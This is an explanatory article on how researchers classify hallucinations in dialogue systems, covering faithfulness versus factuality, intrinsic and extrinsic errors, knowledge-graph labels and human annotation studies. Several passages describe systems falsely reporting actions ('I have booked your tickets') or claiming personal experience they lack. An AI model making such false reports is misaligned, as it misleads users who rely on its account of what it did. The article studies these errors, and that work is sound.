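# How Researchers Classify Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems

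## What counts as invented content in a conversation

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people. Current systems run on language models, which compose a reply word by word from patterns in their training text. The replies are fluent, but some contain names, details or promises that have no basis, which researchers call hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated, then through summarisation research to its current loose use for almost any fluent falsehood.

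Defined more carefully, a hallucination is content in a reply that a reference contradicts or does not support. The reference may be a set of supplied facts, the earlier conversation, or the world at large. Even when the reference is settled, a reply may name the wrong person, add a detail nobody supplied, or report an action that never took place. Researchers have developed several schemes for classifying these errors, and the choice of scheme matters because a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing systems) counts only the errors its scheme includes.

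### Conversations with supplied facts

In open-ended chat a rater often has nothing to check a reply against. Much of the research therefore uses knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which the system receives some facts or a text and should base its reply on them. The facts often come from a knowledge graph, a store of statements in three parts: subject, relation, object. Each statement is a triple. Three triples about one film might read:

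- (Inception, directed by, Christopher Nolan)
- (Inception, stars, Leonardo DiCaprio)
- (Inception, release year, 2010)

Most of the early material comes from two datasets. For the first, *OpenDialKG*, Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired crowd workers to talk about films, books, sport and music, and recorded which triples from the Freebase knowledge graph linked the things they mentioned. One worker started the conversation from a given name or title, and the partner chose from a list of related facts when replying. The dataset contains 15,673 dialogues and 91,209 turns.

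*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) used running text instead of triples. One person, the "wizard", saw Wikipedia passages and chose a sentence to base a reply on, or marked that none was suitable. The other, the "apprentice", did not see the passages and played a curious learner. The dataset has 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

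People wrote both datasets, and they did not always keep to their source text. Dinan and colleagues told the wizards to be engaging and not to parrot the text, so many wizard turns mix evidence with small talk, opinion and outside knowledge, as *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) notes. Whether those additions count as hallucinations depends on the standard used.

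### The source or the world

Liu and colleagues describe a case where two standards conflict. A model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would mark this answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would mark it correct.

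The two standards are usually called faithfulness, meaning that the supplied source supports the content, and factuality, meaning that the content is true in the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness and keeps factuality separate. Other surveys use the word for both failures. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, distinguishes "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination".

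Under a faithfulness standard, a true statement can be a hallucination. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) applied this standard strictly, counting a reply as hallucinated if a reader cannot fully verify it from the supplied text, "even if it is true in the real world". Personal opinions and experiences count too. When two linguists applied this rule to 200 human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, they found hallucination in 62 percent, most of it mixed with faithful content. Because the rule also counts true statements that the text does not support, this figure is not a rate of falsehood. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) similarly told raters to mark any claim that neither the supplied knowledge nor the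 conversation supports, even if they knew it to be true. They made an exception for small talk and generic phrases.

Such a strict rule spares raters from searching for outside evidence, and it suits a business whose chatbot should repeat only the company's documents. Ji and colleagues add that unverifiable content is risky even when some of it turns out to be true. But they note that researchers tolerate additions more readily in dialogue than in summarisation, because a good conversational partner has to be engaging as well as faithful.

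Liu and colleagues propose that each benchmark's designers state what the reference is, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Their definition is narrower than the rule in the Wizard of Wikipedia audit. They count a claim as hallucinated only if the reference makes it false, and would label a claim that the reference leaves open "unknown". The two definitions therefore give different results for every unsupported detail, unless the designer declares the source complete.

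### One source, six replies

The table uses the same three facts about *Inception* for a case in which a user asks about the film and the system cannot buy tickets. It gives one faithful reply and five faulty ones. The kinds of error follow, with small changes, the six labels that Zhang and colleagues devised for sorting real and artificial hallucinations.

| Reply | Kind | Against the three supplied facts | In the world |
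|---|---|---|---|
| "Christopher Nolan directed Inception, which came out in 2010." | Faithful | Supported | True |
| "Steven Spielberg directed Inception." | Entity swap | Contradicted | False |
| "Nolan's Inception won four Academy Awards." | Attribute addition | Not mentioned | True |
| "Leonardo DiCaprio directed Christopher Nolan in Inception." | Relation change (exchanged roles) | Contradicted | False |
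| "Inception came out in 2010, so it turned ten in 2015." | Faulty inference | Contradicted, after a little arithmetic | False |
| "I have booked your tickets." | Overclaiming | Not mentioned | False |

The two standards give different results only for the Academy Awards reply. A faithfulness benchmark penalises it and a factuality benchmark does not, so a system that often makes such remarks would score poorly on the first and well on the second.

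The ticket reply is awkward in a different way, because it has to be checked against the system's own abilities and the record of what it did, not against the triples or an encyclopaedia. The same would hold for "I saw it at the cinema in 2010", a false claim of experience.

Even the Spielberg reply counts as a contradiction only if the rater assumes that the triples list every director, because a triple that names Nolan as director does not rule out a second one. In schemes built on knowledge graphs, the classification depends instead on whether the wrong name occurs in the relevant part of the graph.

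### Contradicting the source and adding to it

The table's "contradicted" and "not mentioned" categories correspond to the field's most common distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Generally, an intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error adds something that cannot be verified from it. Naming Spielberg as the director is an intrinsic error, and mentioning the Academy Awards is an extrinsic one.

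The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained raters judge five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist. The raters marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. They labelled it intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. In an intrinsic example, a system summarising a report on the London mayoral race called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office, but nothing in it describes him as a former mayor. In an extrinsic example, another system added the year 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the article.

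The four systems, all now obsolete, added information that was not in the source (extrinsic content) in 63 to 72 percent of their summaries and misused information from the source (intrinsic content) in 17 to 20 percent. The journalists added information in 73 percent of theirs, since reporters write from background knowledge. The researchers presumed the journalists' additions were true, but over 90 percent of the systems' additions were wrong.

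A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reported a very different figure for the same collection of articles. Of the names, dates and numbers that a newer system had added, Cao and colleagues judged 441 true and 421 false or impossible to verify. The newer system probably explains part of the gap, and the unit of counting may explain another part. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary false, and they counted a summary as factual only if all three raters agreed. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately. A summary with one true addition and one false one would count as a single failure under the 2020 method, but as one true item and one false item under the 2021 method.

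The definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination have also changed. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from, whereas Ji and colleagues, who later applied the terms to dialogue, sort them by whether the source contradicts the reply. The two tests usually agree, but they give different results for the reply "Leonardo DiCaprio wrote Inception". It is intrinsic under the first test because every name in it comes from the supplied facts, but extrinsic under the second because those facts don't include who wrote the film.

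The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still uses the later sense and adds that extrinsic content can be accurate. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for Korean financial chatbots that look up documents before answering, draws a similar line but uses the plainer terms "contradictory" and "unverifiable". *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022) instead uses "intrinsic" for non-factual statements and "extrinsic" for irrelevant replies. In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data. The remark about Academy Awards probably wouldn't meet that definition, since the training text of any large model very likely contains the fact. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper uses to interpret its percentage of "extrinsic hallucinations".

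### Agreement between raters, and the scoring of detectors

Because the categories rest on judgement, researchers have several people label the same replies and measure how well they agree. Raw agreement overstates their consistency, since two people guessing at random will sometimes choose the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

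Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies, each calls 60 faithful and 40 hallucinated, and they agree on 80. They would agree on 52 by chance alone (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.583. Zhang and colleagues report the same value for their labels on OpenDialKG replies and describe it as moderate.

Raters can have high raw agreement on a rare category without ever agreeing on which replies belong to it. Suppose two raters each label 5 of 100 replies as hallucinated, but never the same ones. They still agree on 90 replies, but chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. A scheme with many rarely used labels is vulnerable to this problem.

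Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead, can be calculated with missing labels, and uses the same scale. In the Wizard of Wikipedia audit, Dziri and colleagues obtained a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 from linguists and 0.75 from crowd workers using the same categories, so the figure depends on who does the labelling as well as on the scheme. High agreement doesn't make a definition right, because raters can apply a doubtful rule consistently.

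A detector is a model or method that judges whether a reply contains a hallucination, and F1 measures how well its judgments match the human labels. Suppose 40 of 100 replies contain hallucinations, and a detector flags 50 replies, 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of hallucinations that it catches, is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67, and it drops sharply if either one is poor.

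Researchers often compute F1 for the faithful replies as well and average the two scores, a measure called macro-F1. The best detector in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues scored 0.812 on faithful replies and 0.713 on hallucinated ones, for an average of 0.762. The average therefore overstates how well the detector finds hallucinations, which is its purpose. The researchers also used the replies with confident ratings for testing and the doubtful ones for tuning, so the scores apply to the clearer cases.

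### Uses of the types

A yes-or-no label is enough to rank systems, but *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of software agents in industrial work, argues that it discards the information an engineer needs to improve one. This is the paper's main argument for classifying hallucinations by type. Knowing the type also helps raters decide what evidence to consult. The three triples are enough for the Spielberg reply, but a rater must search elsewhere to learn whether the Academy Awards remark is true, and needs a record of the system's actions to check the ticket reply.

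Researchers also use hallucination types to create test and training data. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a detector for OpenDialKG replies but had no labelled examples, so they deliberately corrupted good replies. In some they replaced a name with another of the same kind, and in others they swapped subject and object, which produced sentences such as "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". The trained detector marked suspect names, and a second component searched the knowledge graph for names that fitted. This method can correct a reply that names the wrong director, but not one that reports a booking that was never made. Fixing that problem requires either a working booking tool or a system that tells users it has none.

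*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that these types are limited because they describe only how a text relates to a reference, not what the reader does with it. An unsupported remark about Academy Awards does not harm the user, but a false report of a booking may leave someone at the cinema without a seat.

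## Labelling errors by their place in a knowledge graph

When the supplied facts form a knowledge graph, a researcher can classify an error by looking up the names it contains in the graph. Dziri and colleagues did this in 2021 when they built the correction system Neural Path Hunter. They defined a reply as containing a hallucination if it makes a factual statement unsupported by any valid path in the "k-hop subgraph" around the topic of conversation.

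A hop is one step along a triple, from one entity (a thing with its own entry in the graph) to another. The k-hop subgraph holds everything within k hops of the topic. From *Inception*, one hop leads to Christopher Nolan, Leonardo DiCaprio and the year 2010, and a second hop leads from Nolan to his other films, such as *The Dark Knight*. The true remark "Nolan also directed The Dark Knight" therefore counts as a hallucination if k is 1 but not if k is 2, because that film is two hops from *Inception*.

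A larger k means that fewer true remarks are labelled as errors, because each extra hop greatly enlarges the set of supported statements. The graph that Moon and colleagues supplied with OpenDialKG has 1,190,658 triples and 100,813 entities, so an average entity appears in about 24 triples. A larger k also brings more of the wrong names inside the subgraph, which changes how some errors are labelled, because the label depends on whether the wrong name is inside or outside.

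### Names from outside and inside the graph

Dziri and colleagues call an error extrinsic if it adds new text that matches no valid triple in the subgraph. Their example is a reply that names Jay Roach as the director of *Titanic*. They call an error intrinsic if it misuses a subject or object from the subgraph "such that there is no direct path between the two entities". Their example is the claim that Roach produced *Meet the Parents*, a film he directed.

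The second example does not fit the definition well. Roach directed the film, so the two have a direct link, and the reply only states a different relation. The researchers later describe intrinsic errors as false relationships that misuse the relation in a triple, which does cover this case. But the claim about Roach is true, because he was one of the film's four producers. A true statement can look like an intrinsic error if the graph lacks the relevant triple, so neither "intrinsic" nor "extrinsic" guarantees that a statement is false.

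The error "Steven Spielberg directed Inception" is intrinsic in the general sense but extrinsic under these definitions, because Spielberg does not appear among the facts about the film. "Leonardo DiCaprio directed Inception" is intrinsic in both senses.

Researchers have used both senses on the same dataset. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, cite Neural Path Hunter for the two terms but define "intrinsic" as contradicting the conversation or the supplied knowledge. In their example, a system names Patrick Stewart as the director of *X-Men 2*, and they label the name intrinsic because the supplied triple lists Bryan Singer as the director. Under the graph-based rule, the label would depend on whether the subgraph includes Stewart at all, for instance as a cast member.

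Ji and colleagues had three raters judge 100 replies from each of several systems. For GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter's corrections, the raters found extrinsic errors in 18 percent of replies and intrinsic errors in 8.67 percent, a ratio of about two to one. In the 2021 study, described next, the ratio for uncorrected GPT-2 was as high as nine to one. The change of definition may explain part of the difference, and the corrections probably explain some too, since they replace suspect names with names from the graph.

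### The 2021 human study

To learn how often each kind of error occurs, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on OpenDialKG and collected 1,500 of its replies, 300 from each of five decoding methods. A decoding method is a rule for choosing the next word from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. Beam search tracks several partial sentences at once and picks the one that is most likely as a whole. The other three methods draw words at random from a shortlist. Top-k sampling used the 20 most likely words, and nucleus sampling, with two settings, used the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 0.5 or 0.9.

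Three trained raters judged each reply, and the majority decided. They marked replies with hallucinations as extrinsic, intrinsic or both, and the rest as faithful or generic ("I don't know about that"). Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.72 over all the questions, including ones about coherence and grammar, so it does not show how well the raters agreed on whether a hallucination was extrinsic or intrinsic.

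Under greedy decoding, 17.66 percent of replies had only extrinsic errors and 2 percent had only intrinsic errors. Under top-k sampling, these figures rose to 28.33 and 7 percent. Including replies with both kinds, about 21 percent of replies had errors under greedy decoding and 40 percent under top-k.

Extrinsic errors lead by too wide a margin for sampling error to explain. The intrinsic figures are much less certain. Two percent is only six of the 300 replies, and the 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 3.5 points includes zero.

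The researchers suggest that the model often gives the correct continuation the highest probability, so sampling at random makes errors more likely. The gap between greedy decoding and top-k sampling fits this explanation, but the results for the two nucleus settings don't. The more cautious setting (0.5) produced slightly more hallucinations than the looser one, 33 percent against 32, though the difference was only four replies.

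It is also somewhat unclear which reference the raters applied. They saw the "gold" triples, which are attached to the reply in the dataset, along with the other facts one hop from the topic. But the question on their form was whether the reply was hallucinated "with respect to the gold knowledge triples". Under that wording, a statement supported only by a neighbouring triple is hallucinated, even though it is faithful under the published definition.

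GPT-2 was trained on human replies that also strayed from the graph. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8 percent of the replies in OpenDialKG name entities that neither the conversation nor the one-hop subgraph supports. They suggest this partly explains the model's extrinsic errors, since a model trained to imitate such replies will learn to add unsupported entities too.

As in the Wizard of Wikipedia audit, these unsupported additions may still be true. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the only supplied triple lists Judy Davis as an actor in *The Ref*, but the human partner replied that she also starred in *My Brilliant Career*, which is true. Some of the extra names may have come from the graph itself, because Moon and colleagues let workers choose facts two hops from the topic, which a one-hop subgraph can leave out.

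### Eight kinds of wrong name

A wrong name can be close to the right one or absurdly far from it, but the two-way division doesn't separate these cases. Das, Saha and Srihari (2022), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, therefore split the two categories into eight types. Their examples use a conversation about Batman films in which a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*. The expected answer is Christopher Nolan.

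| Type | Answer given instead | Why it has this label |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Steven Spielberg | Outside the subgraph, but similar to Nolan |
| Extrinsic-hard | Joe Biden | Outside the subgraph; a person, but otherwise unlike Nolan |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Warner Bros. | Outside the subgraph; an organisation, which the scheme groups with people |
| Intrinsic-soft | *The Dark Knight Rises* | Inside the subgraph and closely related to Nolan |
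| Intrinsic-hard | United States of America | Inside the subgraph, as Nolan's country, but very unlike him |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | *Batman Begins* | Inside the subgraph and already mentioned in the conversation |
| History-corrupted extrinsic | Warner Bros., after an earlier turn called *Spider-Man* the sequel to *The Dark Knight Rises* | An extrinsic error that follows earlier errors |
| History-corrupted intrinsic | *The Dark Knight*, after the same earlier mistake | An intrinsic error that follows earlier errors |

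Real systems do give answers similar to the sillier ones here. When Neural Path Hunter tried to correct a false statement about the footballer Wayne Rooney's marriage, it took a name from nearby in the graph and produced "Yes, he is married to United Kingdom". In the eight-type scheme, this would be an intrinsic-hard error.

The labels overlap because they combine three criteria: whether the wrong name is in the subgraph, how closely it resembles the expected one, and whether the conversation had already gone wrong. In their instructions to raters, Das and colleagues give "The Dark Knight was the director" as an example of an intrinsic-soft error, but the user has just mentioned that film, so the answer also fits the description of intrinsic-repetitive. They reuse the sentence as the example of a history-corrupted intrinsic error, changing only the earlier conversation. The history-corrupted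 types are meant for errors that earlier mistakes influenced, but a rater can see that an earlier turn was wrong without being able to tell whether it caused the later error.

"Soft" and "hard" are also difficult to apply because a rater cannot judge how similar two names are without knowing which name to expect. The instructions included a correct reply for illustration, but raters were told that the real tasks would not have one, so they had to work out the expected name from the supplied triples. This is easy when the user asks who directed a film, but much harder when the user asks for a similar film, since many answers would do. Most of OpenDialKG's dialogues (12,320 of 15,673) come from a task in which one partner recommends films or books.

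### The 2022 human study

Das and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with their longer list. They also trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG and sampled 200 replies from each of four decoding settings. Two crowd workers labelled each reply, and a computer science graduate student made additional checks. The workers found the task hard to learn, and even those with high approval ratings made mistakes in the early rounds. The student sent them feedback, particularly when someone chose the same answers ten times in a row.

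The researchers rejected 21 percent of the annotation tasks for poor quality and obtained an alpha of 0.74 on the rest. This is slightly higher than the 2021 study's 0.72, but it measures agreement among coached workers with the worst work excluded. Untrained workers using the same eight labels would probably agree less.

The table compares the results with those from 2021 for the four decoding settings that the studies share. All figures are percentages. The 2021 columns leave out replies that contained both kinds of error, which made up another 1.66 to 4.33 percent.

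| Decoding | Extrinsic, Dziri and colleagues | Extrinsic, Das and colleagues | Of which extrinsic-soft | Intrinsic, Dziri and colleagues | Intrinsic, Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.66 | 18.78 | 10.91 | 2.00 | 2.3 |
| Beam search | 18.33 | 17.12 | 8.8 | 3.33 | 3.48 |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 25.33 | 26.57 | 15.5 | 4.00 | 5.03 |
| Nucleus 0.5 | 23.33 | 27.27 | 14.77 | 5.33 | 9.6 |

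Different raters using different forms found roughly the same split between extrinsic and intrinsic errors, which is good evidence that the split is repeatable for GPT-2 on this dataset. Both studies used the same kind of model and the same conversations, so they provide little evidence about other systems.

Extrinsic-soft was the most common type in every setting, making up 8.8 to 15.5 percent of replies and 40 to 52 percent of all errors found. When GPT-2 named the wrong thing, it often named something plausible. A reader without the graph would notice if it gave Joe Biden as a film's director, but could easily miss the error if it gave Spielberg.

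The study gives much less information about the rare types. Das and colleagues describe intrinsic-hard as the least common, but their own averages across the four settings put intrinsic-soft slightly lower, at 0.92 percent against 1.03. Neither ranking is very reliable, because one percent of 200 replies is two replies. Some entries are as low as 0.2 percent, which would be less than half a reply, so the percentages evidently do not count whole replies. The overall alpha does not show how well raters agreed on these types, since they can reach a good score by agreeing on the common labels.

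### Whether names are the main problem

Dziri and colleagues concluded that their system hallucinated mainly by inserting wrong entities, and they designed Neural Path Hunter to replace them. Their human study does not directly support this conclusion. It shows that GPT-2 mostly added material from outside the graph, but annotators recorded only whether an error was extrinsic, intrinsic or both, not whether it involved a name, a property or a relation. An extrinsic error is any new stretch of text without a matching triple, so it could be a name, an award or a detail of the plot.

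The eight-type scheme can only record hallucinations as substitutions, because each type describes which entity replaced the expected one. Das and colleagues asked raters to copy out up to three "irrelevant" phrases and choose a type for each, with no "other" option. For example, a system might say "Nolan's Inception won four Academy Awards" when the supplied facts do not mention awards. Both names are correct, so neither is a substitution. A rater would still have to label the claim as a substitution or leave it unmarked.

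Part of the difficulty is that a graph stores genres and release years as entries, just as it does people and films, so a wrong property can look like a wrong entity. Ji and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a user asks what genre *Windtalkers* is, and the only supplied triple lists Nicolas Cage as an actor in it. The human partner answers "thriller" and the system "sci-fi", and the researchers classify both answers as extrinsic. In a graph-based scheme, each answer is an entity from outside the subgraph, though someone sorting errors by content would call it an added attribute of a correctly named film.

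Relations cause a similar ambiguity. "Leonardo DiCaprio directed Inception" could be a sentence about the director with the wrong name, or a sentence about DiCaprio with "directed" in place of "starred in". Das and colleagues label it by the name alone. The distinction matters to an engineer because it determines whether to correct the name or the verb.

Some independent evidence nonetheless suggests that GPT-2 often got names wrong. When asked about Roald Dahl, the system in the 2021 study replied that he also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are both by H. G. Wells. Dziri and colleagues also had people mark the exact hallucinated words in 500 replies generated by greedy decoding. Sorting those words by kind would have shown what share were names, but the researchers used them only to score a detector. The detector was trained only on corrupted names, yet it reached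 a recall of 61 percent and a precision of 83 percent, which suggests that names accounted for a large share of the errors. The 39 percent it missed may have been errors of another kind, or wrong names it failed to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues used a different set of labels and got very different results. Of the hallucinations they sorted from a GPT-4 chatbot on OpenDialKG, they labelled 54 percent as added attributes and only 5 percent as "new entities". GPT-4 is a far stronger model than GPT-2, so the difference could come from the labels, the model, or both. The finding of 2021 and 2022 may therefore not extend beyond the small models of that period.

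Newer work on OpenDialKG still scores the names in replies. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, tested Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes, released in 2024 and early 2025. They hid one end of the supplied triple, as in (Inception, directed by, X), and had another model find the words in the reply that fill the gap. They scored the overlap between those words and the correct name. The six models scored between 76 and 87 out of 100, even though they were prompted to stick to the supplied knowledge.

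The researchers replaced the names in the conversation and the triples with codes such as "P1" to test whether the models were using information from their training. Scores rose by 3.6 to 5 points for the four larger models and by 1.5 points or less for the two smallest. Information from training therefore seems to cause some of the errors. In one case, a model given the real names had treated Julia Roberts as married to Tom Hanks.

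However, a low score on this test does not necessarily mean a high rate of hallucination, because a reply that leaves out the expected name loses marks even if everything in it is true. A reply can also get full marks even though it contains a hallucination. For example, "Christopher Nolan directed Inception, which won nine Academy Awards" would get full marks because the name is right and the invented number of awards is not scored.

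Names are a practical focus because they are easy to mark and look up. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a detector that checks names, dates and citations while a model is still generating text. The paper describes this focus as a design choice that gives clean training labels but does not cover every kind of factual error. The automatic labelling process sometimes marked whole phrases or clauses because no single entity in them was wrong.

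### Claims about the speaker

Graph-based labels fit worst when a reply concerns the system itself. A rater using the 2021 definition might call "I have booked your tickets" extrinsic because it is new text that matches no triple in the graph. But that label would put a false report of an action in the same category as naming the wrong director.

The choice of data made such remarks less likely to appear. OpenDialKG's workers could ignore the suggested facts and just chat, but Dziri and colleagues removed every example without an annotated path through the graph, keeping 29,222 of 77,430. This filtering made sense for a study of supplied facts, but it also removed many of the turns in which people talk about their own tastes and experiences.

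Even grounded replies contain some remarks of this kind. The sample task on the form that Das and colleagues used is about the Indian cricketer Gautam Gambhir. The supplied facts connect him to the tennis player Venus Williams because both are athletes. In the reply, the speaker claims to know nothing about Gambhir and to be more of a tennis fan, then names Gambhir as a favourite player. A rater could mark the second "Gambhir" as the wrong name. The form had no label for the claim to be a tennis fan, which would be false if a program made it.

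## Labelling replies by what the speaker is doing

Schemes built around wrong names are a poor fit for some replies, such as a speaker's claim to be a tennis fan. Other schemes classify the whole reply. Raters judge how far the supplied text supports it, and in the most detailed version they also record what the speaker is doing, such as stating a fact or giving an opinion. Researchers developed these schemes on datasets such as Wizard of Wikipedia, which have no graph to search for names.

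### From three categories to five

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduces BEGIN, a test set of about 12,000 replies by four dialogue systems. Raters sorted the replies into three categories. A reply is fully attributable if the supplied document supports everything in it. It is not fully attributable if it contains anything the document does not support, even something true. A reply is generic if it is too vague to convey information, such as "Hello there!" or "I don't know about that."

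The researchers first tried to divide the unsupported replies further, into relevant additions, contradictions of the document and off-topic remarks. In a pilot study they found these boundaries hard to define and annotate, so they dropped the subdivision. BEGIN therefore has no counterpart to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. With three categories, the raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7 and judged about 70 percent of the replies not fully attributable.

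The generic category exists because a reply such as "I don't know about that" does less harm than an invented answer. Automatic measures don't always reflect this difference. Those that compare a reply's words or meaning with the document gave generic replies a lower median score than unsupported ones, because invented answers are more likely to reuse words from the document.

Dziri and colleagues extended the scheme to five labels for their 2022 audit of human-written conversations. The examples below are human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia.

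| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The text supports the whole reply | The partner wonders where dragons originated. The speaker is not sure, but knows that they feature in the myths of many cultures, as the text states. |
| Hallucination | A reader cannot verify the reply from the text | The text describes how time-travel stories work. The speaker names a Harry Potter story as a favourite. |
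| Partial hallucination | The text supports only part of the reply | The speaker agrees with the partner about how people portray romance, then repeats the text's description of love. |
| Generic | The reply conveys no factual information | The text covers the origins of hard rock. The speaker asks whether the partner is a fan. |
| Uncooperative | The text supports the reply, but the reply does not help the partner | The partner cannot find a job and asks what the speaker does. The speaker explains what marketing is for. |

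The last label is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which include being relevant. The remark about marketing is faithful to its source, so a test of support alone would miss the failure that this label identifies.

The romance example shows how strict the scheme is. The unsupported part of that reply only agrees with something the partner just said, but the raters checked replies against the text alone, and their form listed acknowledging the partner's information as a type of unsupported content. Zhang and colleagues accept the conversation as support and exempt small talk, so they might well have passed the same reply.

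### Speech acts

Dziri and colleagues also labelled each reply with one or more speech acts, taken from a system for coding talk that William Stiles published in 1992. There are six:

- **Disclosure** reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings, experiences, wishes or intentions ("I love Inception").
- **Edification** gives information that is in principle objective ("Christopher Nolan directed Inception").
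- **Advisement** guides the listener's behaviour ("You should watch it").
- **Confirmation** compares the speaker's experience or view with the listener's ("I agree, the ending is confusing").
- **Question** asks for information or guidance ("Have you seen it?").
- **Acknowledgement** shows only that the speaker has received the message ("Oh, okay").

These labels describe the kind of statement, whether or not it is true. "Steven Spielberg directed Inception" is also edification, because it makes an objective claim, even though the claim is wrong. Some disclosures are not hallucinations. The dragon reply counts as both entailment and disclosure, although strictly the text doesn't support the speaker's "I'm not sure". The Harry Potter reply is both disclosure and edification.

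### The audit of human-written replies

The audit covered three datasets used to train dialogue systems: Wizard of Wikipedia; CMU-DoG, in which people discuss films with the help of Wikipedia articles; and TopicalChat, in which they chat about many subjects using facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and the news. The two linguists, both students, labelled 200 replies from each dataset. They had trained by discussing cases with the researchers and writing justifications for 50 of their ratings.

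The table gives their results. The figures are percentages of replies, except in the last three rows.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 19.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Partial hallucination | 42.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| Entailment | 24.1 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Uncooperative | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Generic | 5.3 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Disclosure, as a percentage of hallucinations | 50.9 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
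| Fleiss' kappa, five labels | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Fleiss' kappa, speech acts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The three datasets have similar hallucination rates when partial hallucinations are included, at 62 percent for Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5 percent for CMU-DoG and 63.9 percent for TopicalChat. Without them, CMU-DoG's rate is three times that of Wizard of Wikipedia. The paper compares CMU-DoG's 61.4 percent, which excludes partial hallucinations, with TopicalChat's 63.9 percent, which includes them. CMU-DoG's rate is higher when both are counted the same way.

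Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset with the shortest source texts (27 words on average, against 215 and 300 in the other two). They found hallucination in 74.4 percent. Dziri and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the smaller count. Both counts show that most replies contain unsupported material, but the new figure is more than 12 points higher. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, since a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points. The crowdworkers probably applied the rule more broadly. In a separate test on 500 replies, the workers' agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for the five labels and 0.61 for the speech acts.

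In every dataset, more than half of what the raters called hallucination was disclosure, meaning people talking about themselves and their views. The rest included edification, meaning extra facts that may be true or false. The percentages do not show how many replies would count as faithful if raters ignored opinions, because one reply can contain both an opinion and an unsupported fact.

Some of those extra facts may have come from other article text on the wizard's screen. Dinan and colleagues showed wizards the opening paragraphs of several articles but, for simplicity, let them select only one sentence per turn. A wizard who combined two sentences from the same article could therefore write a reply that the selected sentence only partly supports.

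### Whether an opinion can be a hallucination

The high totals depend on the audit's rule that unsupported opinions and experiences count as hallucinations. The main argument for this rule is that the conversations are training data, which Dinan and colleagues collected to replace the human wizard with a program. When a person writes "I absolutely love to surf", it may well be true. A model that learns to write the same sentence has never surfed, so the sentence is false when the model produces it.

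Models of the time did claim personal experience they could not have had. When asked about becoming a paramedic, a system trained on Wizard of Wikipedia claimed to be a nurse who found hospital work tiring. GPT-2, trained on the same data, answered a question about cinematography by claiming 15 years of experience in photography. Someone who wants information gains nothing from such a reply and may trust the system more because of it.

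One argument against the rule is that the wizards were told to be engaging. Dinan and colleagues described the result as a mixture of facts and personal feelings. An audit that calls most of these replies hallucinated applies a standard the wizards were never given. In ordinary conversation, a person who answered every personal question with facts from an encyclopaedia would seem evasive.

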